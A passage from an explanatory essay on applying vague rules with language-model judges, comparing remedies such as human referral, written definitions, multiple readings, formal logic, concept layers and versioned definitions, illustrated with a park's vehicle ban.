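| A definition halves the borderline share | 0 | about 99 |
| People decide all the original borderline claims | 500 | about 48 |
| A definition halves the borderline share, and people decide the rest | 250 | about 49 |
| People decide the claims that an imperfect model flags | 875 | about 65 |

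Referral reduces the number of unstable verdicts more than the definition does, but only if someone can identify the borderline claims. In the last row, people spend more than half their time on clear claims, and the model still decides 100 borderline ones. Adding a definition to perfect referral hardly changes that number of unstable verdicts, but it halves the work for people.

About 48 unstable verdicts remain even with perfect referral because they come from clear claims, so making the category more precise would not remove them. A steadier model that flipped only 0.25% of clear verdicts would reduce the number to about 24.

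Human review is worth paying for when it costs less than the expected damage from an unstable verdict. Suppose a review costs $20 and settles the claim. If a borderline claim has a 0.20 chance of an unstable verdict, reviewing it is worthwhile when such a verdict would do more than $20 / 0.20 = $100 of damage. For a clear claim, with a 0.005 chance, the threshold is $20 / 0.005 = $4,000. If an unstable verdict costs $1,000, people should review the borderline claims and leave the clear ones to the model. If it costs $10,000, they should review both.

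The table doesn't measure accuracy, and a stable verdict can still be wrong. It also leaves out the possibility that the reviewers are unstable too. If they would change their own minds on 20% of the borderline claims, referral would move 100 unstable verdicts from the model to people without reducing their number.

### Written definitions and examples

A definition reduces the number of borderline cases by replacing one contested question with several that are easier to answer. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as a machine with a motor, designed to carry people or goods on land:

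| Object | In ordinary use | Under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Roller skates | Borderline | Not a vehicle |
| Electric skateboard | Borderline | Vehicle |
| Electric wheelchair | Borderline | Vehicle |
| Fuller's truck | Vehicle | Vehicle |

The definition settles all three borderline cases, but it bans wheelchairs, which the council probably didn't want. We can't call this result false, because ordinary usage left open whether wheelchairs count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we judge a way of making a word more precise by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much established usage it preserves.

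Examples can correct a bad verdict, and they help more if they come with a reason. If a council says that electric wheelchairs are not vehicles because its ban on vehicles exists to keep traffic off the paths, that reason also suggests how to treat mobility scooters, which the council didn't mention.

How well a model follows such a definition depends on the wording of the prompt and even on later sentences, and the word's prior meaning can still interfere with the answer. The council could avoid some of the interference by coining a term such as "class V machine". But the model would then have no ordinary usage to fall back on where the definition has a gap.

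### Comparing several readings

Supervaluationism suggests a procedure for words with more than one reasonable reading. The developer writes out the acceptable readings, asks the model to apply each one separately, and treats a verdict as settled only if every reading produces it. For the park rule, one reading might follow the wording, another the aim of preventing noise, and a third the aim of protecting pedestrians. All three ban a motorcycle, but they may lead to different verdicts on an ambulance, and a reviewer can then see which reading led to which verdict. This procedure makes ambiguity collapse less likely.

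Without such a comparison, a user who sees only one verdict may unknowingly get a broad reading, since most of the model judges in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* leaned toward broad readings by default.

The procedure depends heavily on the list of readings. Dinis reports the objection that supervaluationism has no exact standard for which ways of sharpening a word are acceptable. A developer who leaves out an inconvenient reading will get too much agreement, and including a silly one may leave nothing settled. The model also has to apply each reading faithfully, which the developer can test on cases where the right verdict under that reading is obvious.

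### Translating rules into formal logic

A developer can also turn the rule into a formula, such as

banned(x) if vehicle(x) and in_park(x) and not emergency(x).

A person or a model decides whether each condition holds, and an ordinary program applies a formula to those answers to derive the verdict. The program always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. It can't respond to anything the formula leaves out, so the irrelevant features that swayed the models in *Too Fast, Too Shallow* would not sway it. A program can also check a long set of rules for contradictions before anyone applies them.

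However, Hart points out that logic doesn't determine how to interpret a term. The program can't decide whether an electric skateboard satisfies "vehicle(x)", and it will ban Fuller's truck unless someone writes an exception for memorials.

The translation can also introduce errors. If a contract defines "day" in an unusual way, a model translating it could ignore the definition, as models did in the logic problems of Thota and colleagues. The program would then consistently apply the wrong rule. People therefore need to check the formula against cases with known answers.

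### Building named concepts into a model

The remedies described so far don't change the model's own concepts. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) instead insert a layer that measures how strongly an activation points in the direction of each concept in a list of named concepts, rebuilds the activation from those measurements alone and passes it to the later layers. They then retrain those layers to compensate for the lost information.

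They tested this on a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Its activations have 384 numbers, and the layer reduced them to measurements of 100 concepts, which an algorithm had chosen from Wikipedia's categories. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Task | Original accuracy | With concept layers | Same verdict as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news stories | 91.6% | 91.8–91.9% | 95.4–96.5% |
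| Positive or negative reviews | 90.8% | 90.4–91.1% | 93.2–94.4% |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 98.3% | 98.3–98.4% | 98.7–98.9% |

This is good evidence that the model can do these tasks with much less information, but not that the names fit the directions. The rebuilt activation depends only on the space that the 100 directions span, so any other 100 directions spanning the same space, including unnamed mixtures of the concepts, would give the same accuracy.

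Each concept's direction comes from the model's activation for the concept's name, a definition of it or texts about it. The layer therefore uses the model's existing representation of "politics", including any mistakes in it. A developer can measure how strongly a text matches that representation and reduce its influence, but the layer doesn't determine what should count as politics.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger project, the company's own language model Steerling-8B, which was trained with named concepts from the start. It has 33,732 concept labels. Just before the output, the model's score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, additional unnamed concepts and a remainder. If named concepts contributed 2.5 to the score for "banned" and the other two parts contributed 1.5, a reviewer would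 know that over a third of the score had no named source.

Guide Labs claims that the concepts reduce performance only slightly and that this reduction doesn't grow with scale. It also claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own results, so an institution would want independent tests before relying on them for important decisions.

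The company's labeling method raises a further problem for borderline cases. A language model tagged 44 million passages, an algorithm grouped the tags into concepts, and another model learned from the results to label the rest of the training text. For these concepts, the second model's training examples recorded which ones a passage contained, but not which it definitely lacked. This may be enough to learn what a typical passage about vehicles looks like, but it gives little direct information about where the category ends. Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the concepts fitted 2.93 million passages, and the average rating was 3.5 out of 5. It also had people rate the fit on 50 passages.

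### Referring doubtful cases to people

In the invented example, referral reduced the number of unstable verdicts more than any other single measure, so a good way to identify borderline cases would be valuable. But Dinis quotes Bertrand Russell's warning that we can't avoid vagueness by refusing to apply words in the penumbra, because the penumbra has no exact limits either. It will therefore sometimes be unclear whether a case is borderline.

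In an illustration from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry, the threshold for a tall man varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm is then tall by 16% of the thresholds. If an office referred for review every man who is tall by 5% to 95% of them, it would refer heights from about 172 to 188 cm. With limits of 10% and 90%, the range would be about 174 to 186 cm. The meaning of "tall" doesn't favour either range, but the office can choose between them by weighing the work of reviews against the harm from mistakes. Referral is less efficient without an exact limit, but it is still useful.

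A simple way to find doubtful cases is to ask the model the same question in several forms and have a person decide any case on which its verdict changes. This could be expensive. With the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested, people would have had to decide roughly two-thirds of the items, even if the developer used only the five most ordinary forms. The method would also miss cases that a model consistently gets wrong.

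Developers can instead give models the option of answering "can't decide". Some models use it sensibly, but the results in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* don't establish that the newest ones will. An institution would therefore have to test its own model before relying on it to refer doubtful cases.

Reviewers also need to know why they have received a case. If it is a relative borderline case, they should find the missing fact, such as whether a machine has a motor. If it is an absolute borderline case, more research won't help, so someone with the authority should decide it and record the decision as an example for later cases.

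### Does a sharp rule only move the judgment?

Hart also makes the most serious objection to all of these remedies except referral, which is that facts don't come labeled, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding that a word covers them. Suppose the council replaces "vehicle" with "any machine whose motor exceeds 250 watts". An official must still decide whether to use the motor's normal or peak power, and whether a bicycle with a detachable motor counts when the motor is in the rider's bag. The judgment has moved from the rule to the description of the facts, where it may be harder to notice. If a model fills in "motor over 250 watts: yes" and a program derives the verdict, the program's exactness can make the whole decision look more certain than it is.

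Defenders of sharp rules can reply that the remaining judgment is smaller and easier to see, but it is smaller only if people and models judge the rule's conditions more consistently than they answered the original question. Suppose a definition has four conditions, and rewording flips the answer on each 2% of the time. If the flips are independent, at least one condition flips in 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% of cases. Not every flip would change the verdict, but the definition could still be less stable than a single question that flips 5% of the time. An institution can test this by rewording both the conditions and the original question on the same cases and comparing how often the verdict changes.

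The judgment is easier to see if the record includes each classification, who or what made it, and the evidence used. A cyclist appealing a decision can then dispute the reading of "250 watts" instead of arguing about vehicles in general.

This reply is convincing for conditions that people can measure or look up, such as weight, power or a date. It is much weaker for terms such as "harmful" or "reasonable", because the conditions that define them tend to be about as contested as the terms themselves. It also doesn't answer Fuller's objection, since a precise rule can be applied visibly and still produce an absurd result. The council could allow exceptions where a ban would not serve the rule's purpose. That would reintroduce judgment, but only when someone asks for an exception, and the council could publish its reasons.

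### Changing a definition without changing past decisions

Waismann once used "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a definition. Shapiro and Roberts observe that it was perhaps not the best choice, given asteroids, Pluto and the planets of other stars. They describe three ways to handle unexpected cases. Speakers can decide whether the word applies, let it have several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

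New terms are usually safest for official records because they don't change what older documents mean. Suppose a port charges a duty on fish under a rule written when "fish" included whales. If the port later adopts the biologists' definition under the same name, a clerk reading the old accounts may conclude that the whalers overpaid. The port could instead keep "fish (duty)" and "fish (biology)" as separate terms. Carnap's method allows this, since one vague concept can have several exact replacements, one after another or side by side for different purposes.

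An institution that wants to keep the old name can still keep the versions apart:

1. Give every version of the definition a number and a starting date.
2. Store each decision with the facts, the classifications, the version of the definition, the prompt and the version of the model.
3. Before adopting a new version, apply it to past cases and list the verdicts that would change.
4. State whether the new version applies only to future cases or also reopens old ones.

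The third step can reveal changes that nobody intended. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new definition is meant only to exempt electric wheelchairs. It changes 100 of 10,000 past verdicts, but only 70 of these concern wheelchairs. Before attributing the other 30 to the new definition, the institution should rerun the old one with the question reworded. If that also changes about 30 verdicts, the model's ordinary instability is enough to explain them.

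Replacing the model can have the same effect as revising the definition, even if the text stays the same. In the experiments by Bidusa and Markovitch, adding concept layers changed accuracy on reviews by less than half a percentage point because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but 5.6% to 6.8% of individual verdicts differed from the original model's. Retraining the final classifier may have caused some of the changes, but 5.6% to 9.0% of verdicts differed even when the researchers reused the original classifier. Average accuracy doesn't show whose claims changed from "covered" to "not covered", so an institution should compare old and new models case by case. It should also keep the old model for as long as people can appeal its decisions, or keep records complete enough for a person to repeat the reasoning.
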